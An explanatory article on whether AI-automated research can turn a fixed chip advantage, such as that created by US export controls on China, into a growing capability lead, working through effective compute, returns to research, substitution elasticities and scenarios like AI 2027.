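# Can AI-accelerated research turn a fixed compute advantage into a growing capability lead?

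## Compute, algorithms and automated research

Research automation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to test. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) cite his remark in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, because leading AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones.

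Suppose one country or company always has ten times as many AI chips as its rival. Once AI systems do much of the research, the side with more chips can run more automated researchers and test more of their ideas, so its lead in capability might grow even if the chip ratio stays the same. The main case is the United States and China, because US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, but the same reasoning applies to any leader and follower.

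### Physical and effective compute

Compute means the chips available for AI work, or the number of calculations they perform. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, put the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Because a leading company may use only part of its country's compute, the ratio of compute between two countries can be far from the ratio between their leading companies.

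The same chips yield more capability when algorithms, data and training methods improve. Software efficiency (A) is the capability that a unit of physical compute yields, and its growth over time is algorithmic progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give a plain way to measure it: if a model reaches a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) with half the compute that the score took last year, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute (E) is physical compute (C) multiplied by software efficiency:

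E = A × C

Take a leader with ten times the follower's chips and twice its software efficiency. The leader has 10 × 2 = 20 times the effective compute. To match it with its present methods, the follower would need twenty times the chips it has. Write k for the compute ratio, the leader's physical compute divided by the follower's, and the general rule is

leader's E ÷ follower's E = k × (leader's A ÷ follower's A)

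With k fixed, the lead in effective compute can grow only if the ratio of software efficiencies grows.

The formula treats A as a single number, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two reasons why this is a simplification. First, some innovations, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), save more compute in larger training runs, so a leader with more chips can gain more from an idea that both sides know. Second, the saving depends on the test, so any estimate of A should name its benchmark. One technique cut the compute needed for a given score by several times on a set of science questions and by orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems.

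### A fixed ratio between growing sides

A compute ratio is "fixed" when it stays the same as both sides' compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If both sides' compute grows at that rate, a leader with 10 units and a follower with 1 will have 25 and 2.5 after a year, and 62.5 and 6.25 after two. The difference grows from 9 units to more than 56, while the ratio stays at ten. Arguments about AI competition mostly use the ratio because they assume that multiplying compute by a given factor improves capability by about the same amount wherever a developer starts.

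Export controls restrict chips but don't directly affect what researchers in Beijing or Hangzhou know, so the natural baseline for judging them is a constant ratio between the leader's effective compute and the follower's. As Epoch AI points out, if a new technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. On this baseline, controls that hold a follower to a tenth of the leader's chips also hold it to a tenth of the leader's effective compute, year after year. If automated research makes the leader's software increasingly more efficient than the follower's, the same controls are worth more than the chip gap alone would make them. This extra advantage doesn't build up if the leader's methods leak quickly.

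Policy advice already relies on an answer to this question. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends tighter chip controls as one way to extend the American lead and so gain time to manage the risks of automated research. Epoch AI calls research automation a wildcard that could widen the capability gap "even if the compute gap stays fixed".

In practice, compute ratios change. Chinese laboratories can narrow the gap by smuggling chips, renting them abroad through cloud services or waiting for domestic production to improve, while American companies' rapid construction of data centres tends to widen it. Ratios between American developers change too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is quadrupling each year at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and tripling at OpenAI, which would shift the spending ratio between them by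 a third every year. Holding the ratio k constant isolates the effect of software.

### What AI researchers do, and what AI does

An experiment at an AI laboratory begins when someone proposes a change to the training method and someone decides to give it chips ahead of the other ideas in the queue. Engineers write the code for a test and collect or generate the data. The test runs at small scale and then at larger scale, while people watch for crashes and strange readings. Researchers analyse the results, which usually suggest the next idea. The changes that survive go into a long and costly final training run, which produces a model for release. Evaluations guide the tests along the way and measure what the final model can do.

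AI systems contribute most clearly to AI research by writing code. At a July 2025 workshop held by Toner and colleagues, a successful machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company described using internal tools to make about a thousand training environments (practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error), far more than he could have built himself. These are anecdotes from people who pick tasks that suit the tools. Less visibly, language models now judge other models' outputs on a massive scale, to filter training data and grade solutions.

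The evidence is patchier for other parts of the research pipeline. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems help to monitor large training runs. They also cite an early experiment in which models predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. This tested a real but small part of a researcher's judgement, since the models were given both ideas.

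Toner and colleagues divide the work into four ascending levels: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for ideation or strategy. Later that year, IFP cited Anthropic's own tests on open-ended problems, where the model must choose among several possible approaches. IFP judged that models were improving fast at both software engineering and "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth trying, though the evidence on taste was less clear. Outsiders are least able to measure the upper levels, which matter most for any claim of full automation.

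### Where the chips go

Experiment compute is the compute a laboratory uses to test ideas. The rest goes to final training runs, generating synthetic data, running AI systems inside the company, and serving customers. Epoch AI notes that developers often call the experimental runs before a big training run "derisking" runs.

The final training run takes a surprisingly small share of spending on research and development (R&D) compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI in 2024 with the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each released model's final run and compared the total with the company's R&D compute spending.

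| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remainder paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its video models. The figures also measure spending rather than calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while someone looks for a bug, so research accounts for a smaller share of calculations than of spending. Still, the pattern holds across companies of very different sizes. Extra chips let a laboratory test more ideas before it commits to a model, as well as train a bigger one.

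In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's S-1 filing that serving customers took at most 27% of its $8.95 billion in compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic discloses no finer split, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that sum went to experiments and how much to running AI systems as researchers.

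Running AI researchers is the newest use of compute. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference (the running of trained models) a day at the prices outside customers pay. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of the near future, projects that the leading company will use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% for synthetic data. No laboratory has confirmed these projections, but they illustrate how automated researchers may need much less compute than their experiments. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they distribute compute, because growing automation could show up as a shift towards internal inference.

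### Research feedback

Research feedback is the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A laboratory runs many copies of its best model as researchers, which propose changes and use experiment compute to test them. The changes that work raise software efficiency, so the same chips can run more copies or train a more capable model for the next round of research. The supply of chips therefore limits both how many of these researchers a laboratory can run and how many tests they can make.

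The strength of the feedback loop depends on the returns to research (r), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Doubling that input quadruples efficiency if r is 2, but raises it by only about 41% if r is 0.5.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

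### Faster progress and a wider gap

Discussions of research feedback often conflate three questions: whether progress speeds up, whether the leader gains more from the speed-up than the follower does, and whether that difference keeps growing.

Most of the debate concerns speed. Toner and colleagues found that their workshop's participants talked past each other because they had different pictures of how fast automated research would progress. In the first, automation compounds until progress explodes. In the second, AI systems do more and more of the research, but the results are too meagre to drive further gains, and capabilities plateau. In the third, the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about the parts of a system that haven't been sped up. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only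 people can do. All four describe the speed of a single stream of research, and none includes a rival.

To distinguish the pace of progress from the size of the lead, suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, and both have the same software efficiency, which has been doubling every year.

- Automation makes efficiency quadruple every year on both sides. Progress is much faster, and the ratio of effective compute is still 10.
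- The leader automates first and gains one extra doubling before the follower catches up in speed. The ratio rises to 20 and stays there.
- The leader gains an extra doubling every year. The ratio goes to 20, 40, 80, while the chip ratio remains 10.

Evidence about the pace of progress cannot distinguish between these cases. IFP reports that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its newest models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up. Even if Anthropic is right, we would not know whether followers had sped up as well. Whether a fixed compute ratio can produce a growing lead depends on who gains more from AI-accelerated research and for how long.

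A lead can be measured as a capability gap or a calendar lag. The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower on a stated scale at one date. A common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The calendar lag is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. The June 1 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 ECI points, or about four months, since January 2026. The lag depends on the scale used, and Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months on its separate index of cyber skills.

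The capability gap between a leader and a follower, measured in points, can grow even if the time lag between them stays the same. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower stays six months behind, the gap doubles.

Followers can acquire a leader's advances through publication, staff moves, imitation, theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). This process, called diffusion, works against any lead the research loop creates, and much of the dispute is about how fast it happens.

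On one view, the capability lead compounds, because more chips produce more automated research, which lets the same chips produce even more. On a second view, the lead grows for a while and then levels off, because research meets limits that extra chips cannot remove. The economist Philip Trammell stresses one such limit, the difficulty of dividing work among ever more virtual researchers, in the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On a third view, followers keep pace, because the leader's discoveries reach them soon enough and cheaply enough to cancel the advantage of finding them first.

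## The case that the leader's advantage compounds

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on reasoning tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that chip controls now mattered more. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help to make smarter AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

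Amodei called this only a possibility. His version also depends on a threshold, whether China gets millions of chips, rather than on a ratio. He guessed that DeepSeek's chip count was then within a factor of two or three of a major American company's, so R1 was a poor test of the effects of a tenfold shortage.

Three months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a race in which the ratio of compute between the two sides stays fixed. OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, has twice the compute of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in both February and August 2027. In February, Chinese agents steal the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenBrain's research model, Agent-2. By August, the two sides stand as follows:

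| August 2027 in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 10% |
| Model doing the research | Agent-3 | Stolen Agent-2, with further training |
| Research progress multiplier | 25 | 10 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. Espionage has cut its lag from about six months in mid-2026 to two. But with a multiplier of 25, meaning that algorithmic progress is 25 times as fast as the same company would manage without AI help, two months contain about four years of progress at the unaided pace. DeepCent is therefore much further behind than a two-month lag would normally imply. AI 2027 describes much of its scenario as "guesswork".

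*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, responds to readers who thought the group's scenario underrated China. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expects that five-to-one ratio to last through 2027. Yet it forecasts an American lead of only three to six months, because the compute gap between the competing projects is smaller. China could concentrate 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the largest American company holds 15% to 20%, at most twice as much.

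In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) expected compute advantages to produce a "self-reinforcing cycle", since the side with more chips can also run more of the experiments that lead to new methods. Egan's forecast of a widening gap relies partly on export controls having a greater effect over time, so it combines growth in the ratio of the leader's chips to its rival's with growing returns from a fixed ratio.

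In April 2026, Epoch AI described AI-accelerated research as a "wildcard" that could widen the capability lead even if the compute gap stays fixed, because leading companies "can run more of the best AIs to speed up their own AI research". It judged the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years.

A month later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, stated the claim as a fact rather than a possibility. It concludes that because more compute allows more experiments, and models do a growing share of the research, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". The company thinks the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens chip controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models. In the paper's other scenario, these loopholes stay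 open and Chinese companies catch up or even overtake.

Anthropic competes with the companies whose chip supply it wants Washington to restrict, and Egan and the AI Futures Project also argue for tougher chip controls. That doesn't make the mechanism wrong, but they argue mainly from how research works, not from a measured case of compounding, so their case depends on the mechanism being right.

### More researchers

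Epoch AI's phrase "more of the best AIs" refers to two mechanisms. One is quantity, because a side with more chips can run more automated researchers.

As long as people do the research, a laboratory that is short of chips can still hire researchers, and China graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States. Once AI does the research, the supply of research labour depends on compute, so a laboratory that is short of chips is also short of labour.

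The AI Futures Project dismisses a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times because, in its model, even a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster. That dismissal is too hasty for the period before research is automated. If returns to labour were the same at every scale, four times the talent would make progress about 1.9 times faster (1000^0.47 ≈ 25, and 4^0.47 ≈ 1.9), nearly as much as a fivefold compute advantage would on the estimate below. A better reason to discount human talent is that AI workers would far outnumber human researchers. In the project's scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, so a few thousand extra people would hardly change the total.

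The quantity channel works even if both sides have the same model. Suppose someone publishes a model good enough to do research, and the leader can run 100,000 copies of it while the follower can run 10,000. The leader also has ten times as many chips for testing the copies' ideas. If the leader's copies then find a way to double software efficiency, the leader can run 200,000 of them on the same chips. (Amodei notes that gains in training efficiency also make models cheaper to run.) The follower can still run only 10,000 unless it gets the method too.

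By one estimate, automating research would increase the leader's speed advantage. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* (2025), estimated how much having five times less compute would slow algorithmic progress. Progress would be about 2 times slower with the same human researchers, but about 3.5 times slower with fully automated research, because the shortage would then reduce the number of researchers as well as experiments.

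These figures imply an elasticity, the exponent α in the rule that the pace of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power α:

- human researchers: 5^α = 2, so α = ln 2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.43
- automated researchers: 5^α = 3.5, so α = ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.78

With the same exponents, other compute ratios give the following advantages in pace.

| Compute ratio (k) | Leader's relative pace, human researchers | Leader's relative pace, automated researchers |
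|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 6 |

The commenter derived the 3.5 from rougher estimates. They assumed that progress grows with the square root of experiment compute, which is an exponent of 0.5. Fewer chips also mean fewer AI researchers, though each one works as fast and as well as before. Having ten times as many researchers speeds up progress less than having researchers who work ten times as fast, so the commenter gave the number of researchers an exponent of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two exponents add up to 0.75, so a fivefold compute shortage slows progress by a factor of 5^0.75 ≈ 3.3. The commenter rounded this up to 3.5, guessing that experiment compute will matter more once AI does all the research.

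All of this is one person's judgment, and extending it from a fivefold to a tenfold ratio assumes that the exponents don't change. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of frontier development, assumes an exponent of one half even for research by very advanced systems. A tenfold advantage would then multiply the pace by only 3.2. The two guesses differ by almost a factor of two on the number most important to the argument.

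Suppose that the follower's software efficiency doubles once a year, that the leader keeps its speed advantage and that neither side learns from the other. If the leader moves 2.7 times as fast, its relative efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.7 ≈ 3.2 in a year. If it moves 6 times as fast, the factor is 2^5 = 32. Automation makes the lead grow much faster, but the first figure, taken at face value, implies that a tenfold chip advantage should produce a fast-growing software lead even while humans still do all the work. Where no such lead appeared, something such as copying or the rising difficulty of research must have held it back, and automated research would have to overcome the same obstacles.

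The exponents also leave out a disagreement about which discoveries a follower with few chips can make at all. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted past algorithmic advances by whether their benefits appear only with large-scale compute. Three techniques that help at any scale together cut the compute needed for a small language model of 165 million parameters by a factor of about 3.5. The team credited the Transformer, which gains more from scale, with cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 50. Josephson concluded that access to large-scale compute gives a significant research advantage, because some of the best ideas look useless in small tests.

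A critic in the same thread replied that the study's three largest advances had all first appeared in tiny experiments, equivalent to about an hour on one H100 chip. The critic is right that an idea can help most at large scale and still be detectable at small scale, if researchers extrapolate carefully. The team's own experiments covered only one technique that it classed as dependent on scale. If small tests are usually enough, the follower can still find the big ideas, and its compute shortage mainly limits how many ideas it can try.

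The historical record suggests, but doesn't prove, that having more compute helps companies make major advances. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek, which has less, found notable ways to save memory and simplify training, and scarcity may push such companies towards riskier ideas. But the companies with the most chips also pay the highest salaries. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, so a list of inventions alone doesn't show how much compute contributed.

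### Better researchers

A leader can also use a better model for its research (the quality channel). A better model might write code with fewer errors or choose more promising experiments, so the laboratory would get more from each chip it uses for research.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts both channels into one formula:

pace of progress = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

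Here ε is the elasticity, set at one half, and φ is the research productivity of an AI model with capability F. F runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. By assumption, φ rises tenfold between those two points.

A leader with ten times the follower's research compute moves 3.2 times as fast if both sides have the same model. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 on the capability scale, its researchers are also 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26 times as productive as the follower's, and it moves about 4 times as fast. Once the extra speed has widened the lead to 0.3, its researchers are twice as productive and it moves more than 6 times as fast. Compute still contributes a factor of 3.2, but in this formula the difference in speed grows because the research improves the researchers.

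The gap from the quality channel is also much easier to close, because a follower that copies the leader's model gets equally good AI researchers at once. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would have raised China's research speed by nearly 50%. But stealing a model doesn't give the follower more chips to run it on, and even with Agent-2, DeepCent still can't match OpenBrain's pace.

### How many months the leader gains

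Faster research need not make a follower's lag grow forever. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, calculates what a follower needs to keep pace through its own research, without diffusion. A follower six months behind needs the research capacity the leader had six months ago, which lets it repeat the leader's path six months late. That is 0.71 of the leader's present capacity, which requires half of the leader's present compute if the elasticity of research capacity with respect to compute is one half.

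The same reasoning can be applied to a tenfold ratio.

These figures imply that compute quadruples every year. At that rate, the leader had a tenth of its present compute about 20 months ago, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would slip from six months behind towards 20 months behind, and the lag would then stop growing. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the lag would level off at about 30 months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is roughly similar.

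Even without copying, the follower's lag can settle at a fixed length of time if both sides' compute grows and the ratio between them stays fixed. The capability gap may still widen if the leader accelerates. The limit on the lag depends on compute continuing to grow. If automated research brought years of progress within a few months, neither side's chip stock would change much in that time, and the follower would fall further behind every month.

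### When the lead buys more chips

Better models also attract customers, and the revenue can buy more chips. This economic loop can widen a lead too, but by changing the compute ratio itself. Suppose a leader with ten times the chips and twice the software efficiency of its rival uses its extra revenue to reach fifteen times the chips. Its advantage in effective compute rises from 20-fold to 30-fold, while its software lead stays the same.

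In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this kind of loop. A decisive economic advantage arises when feedback among AI capability, its use in the economy and investment keeps widening an early lead until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma simulated two competing blocs under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs diffusion and slow investment eroded the lead, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance.

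In the model, an intelligence explosion was sufficient but not necessary for a bloc to become dominant. A bloc could also become dominant by reinvesting its gains in data centres, or through a "deployment flywheel", in which wide use of AI generates data that improves the next AI system. The flywheel can raise software efficiency at a fixed chip ratio, but it depends on customers using AI, not on automated researchers.

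The cause of a widening gap affects what a follower can do about it. In Sytsma's simulations, followers could often delay or avoid dominance that came from investment and deployment, especially if they acted early, but they could do little about an intelligence explosion once it was under way. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and works reliably, so its results are possible outcomes under those conditions, not forecasts.

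Anthropic relies on both loops in its case. Besides the argument about experiments, it cites American companies' large advantage in revenue and financing, and an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. If the American lead widened under those conditions, Nvidia's growing advantage over Huawei in output might explain the entire increase.

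### What the argument assumes

A chip advantage speeds up the leader's research only if the leader uses the extra chips for research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, every chip that moves into capability research comes out of customer services or safety research. If a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower but puts 20% of them into research while the follower puts in 60%, the leader has only 3.3 times as many chips doing research.

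The leader also has to use its best models internally, preferably before anyone else can. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house and sells a smaller, weaker version. If it had sold Agent-3 itself, rival laboratories could have used the model for their own research, and OpenBrain would have lost much of its quality advantage.

For the lead to grow, the leader's advances must also not leak quickly, but even supporters of this argument concede that many do. The AI Futures Project writes that AI companies constantly take each other's algorithmic ideas, and that this is why the big companies in the United States and China are within about a year of each other. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to distillation. Both think better security would help, but the AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if a government moved them to a military base and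 took away their phones.

Finally, the leader's advantage compounds only if returns to research don't diminish too quickly. If each doubling of efficiency takes far more work than the last, the leader's extra researchers face hard problems while the follower solves easier ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds that, in its model, the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and AI could improve dramatically within months on fixed compute. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* considers such an explosion plausible but uncertain, partly because some innovations help only in larger training runs. The need for larger runs would slow both sides when chips are scarce, but it would slow the follower more.

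## The case that the gap levels off because research meets limits

AI could do all of a laboratory's research without causing explosive progress. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not, because ideas may become harder to find or the feedback loop may run short of some input.

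The same obstacles could stop a lead from growing. The leader gains ground until it reaches a limit, and the gap then settles at a larger but stable size. But the gap can keep growing if the limit slows the follower more than the leader.

### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

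To see how this affects a lead, suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, so the first takes one unit, the second two, and the third four. Two sides start level and learn nothing from each other. The follower does one unit of research a year and the leader does four.

| Years | Follower's efficiency | Leader's efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
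| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 29 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 16 | 61 | 3.8 |

The ratio of the leader's algorithmic efficiency to the follower's rises towards four but never passes it, because the leader spends its extra research effort on harder problems. If the leader also has ten times the chips, its lead in effective compute grows from 10-fold towards 40-fold and levels off. The limit is the same if both sides' research effort grows at the same rate.

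The calendar lag, however, keeps growing. After 15 years the follower has an efficiency of 16, which the leader reached in under four years, so the lag is already more than 11 years. It would level off only if research effort grew exponentially on both sides.

However, if better models do more of the research, the leader's effort will rise above four times the follower's. The lead will keep growing if this feedback more than offsets the rising difficulty of research.

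Some kinds of progress eventually reach a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% of the best possible efficiency, nobody can improve them by more than a factor of two. A leader that reaches such a limit first can improve no further, so its lead in that component eventually disappears as the follower catches up.

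Improving only part of a system also has a limited effect. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. If that process needs a tenth of the compute it did before, the total falls to 55% of its original level. If it needs a hundredth, the total falls to 50.5%. A leader with the hundredfold improvement is therefore only 9% more efficient overall than a follower with the tenfold one. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that stall until AI starts to help with the other process too. They think AI might help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models more efficient to run, and less with new model architectures.

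### Experiments that extra researchers cannot replace

Most of the debate is about experiment compute. Researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether a change to the training method works, and extra researchers get more out of the same chips only if they find better ways to use them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". This is one person's guess, but it suggests that a shortage of chips holds back progress much more than a shortage of people does.

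Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which a business changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Taxis and drivers have an elasticity close to zero, since a second driver is no use without a second taxi. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of one caps output however much there is of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

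A standard formula combines the two inputs as follows, if labour and compute have equal weight:

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose a laboratory has one unit of each and its supply of research labour grows while its chips stay the same. Its research effort would then grow by these factors:

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
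|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

The last three rows look fairly similar when labour increases tenfold, but they differ greatly when AI increases it a hundredfold, which no laboratory has yet experienced.

### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI research. It used data on headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that time, so laboratories that could easily replace people with compute should have greatly increased their compute per person.

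In their baseline analysis, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, because compute per employee rose so much. That makes the two strong substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of raw compute, because developers may need larger experiments as models grow. It divides research compute by training compute to get the number of "near-frontier" experiments a laboratory can run. Training runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the laboratories didn't replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. Theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

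Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The exact share doesn't affect the estimates as long as it stays constant. But the assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The baseline estimate is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when they priced compute another way. The lower value would make labour and compute mild complements.

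Whitfill and Wu conclude that the prospects for a software-only explosion depend on whether researchers need frontier-scale experiments or can extrapolate from small ones. Both later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

### Would automated researchers need fewer chips?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that automating ordinary jobs would matter more to the economy than automating research. Chan and colleagues cite them for the view that a shortage of compute could dampen any acceleration in AI research.

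Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and responds to Epoch AI's version of the argument. Epoch AI argues that if experiments and insight are complements, an acceleration driven by software can last only until compute runs short. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it used the figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing, about 0.7. It concluded that a similar figure in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold.

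Forethought calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.7, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

But Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one, and their median answer was six times. Studies of longer periods find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, perhaps because businesses reorganise. Forethought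 thinks fast AI workers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

The two sides also disagree about what is scarce. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a fixed number of chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments.

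This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but it doesn't rule out milder bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite two- to threefold annual growth in total staff at leading laboratories between 2023 and 2025. A growing workforce could have made up for the shortage of large experiments if the two are only mild complements.

Forethought thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, unlimited AI labour could speed up progress by a factor of 32, so compute would become a serious constraint only late in the process. Although Forethought criticises the bottleneck argument, it still thinks a software explosion is unlikely. It puts the chance at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year without new hardware.

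### A bottleneck leaves the lead in place

Erdil and Barnett's argument and Forethought's reply are both about how fast research can go with a given stock of chips. An example with an elasticity of 0.71, in which the leader has ten units of experiment compute and the follower has one, illustrates how a bottleneck affects a lead.

| Research labour | Follower's effort | Leader's effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
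| Equal numbers of human researchers | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| AI labour in proportion to chips | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Leader's AI labour becomes 100 times as productive | 1 | 39 | 39 |
| Follower's AI labour improves as much | 3.9 | 39 | 10 |
| Unlimited AI labour on both sides | 5.7 | 57 | 10 |

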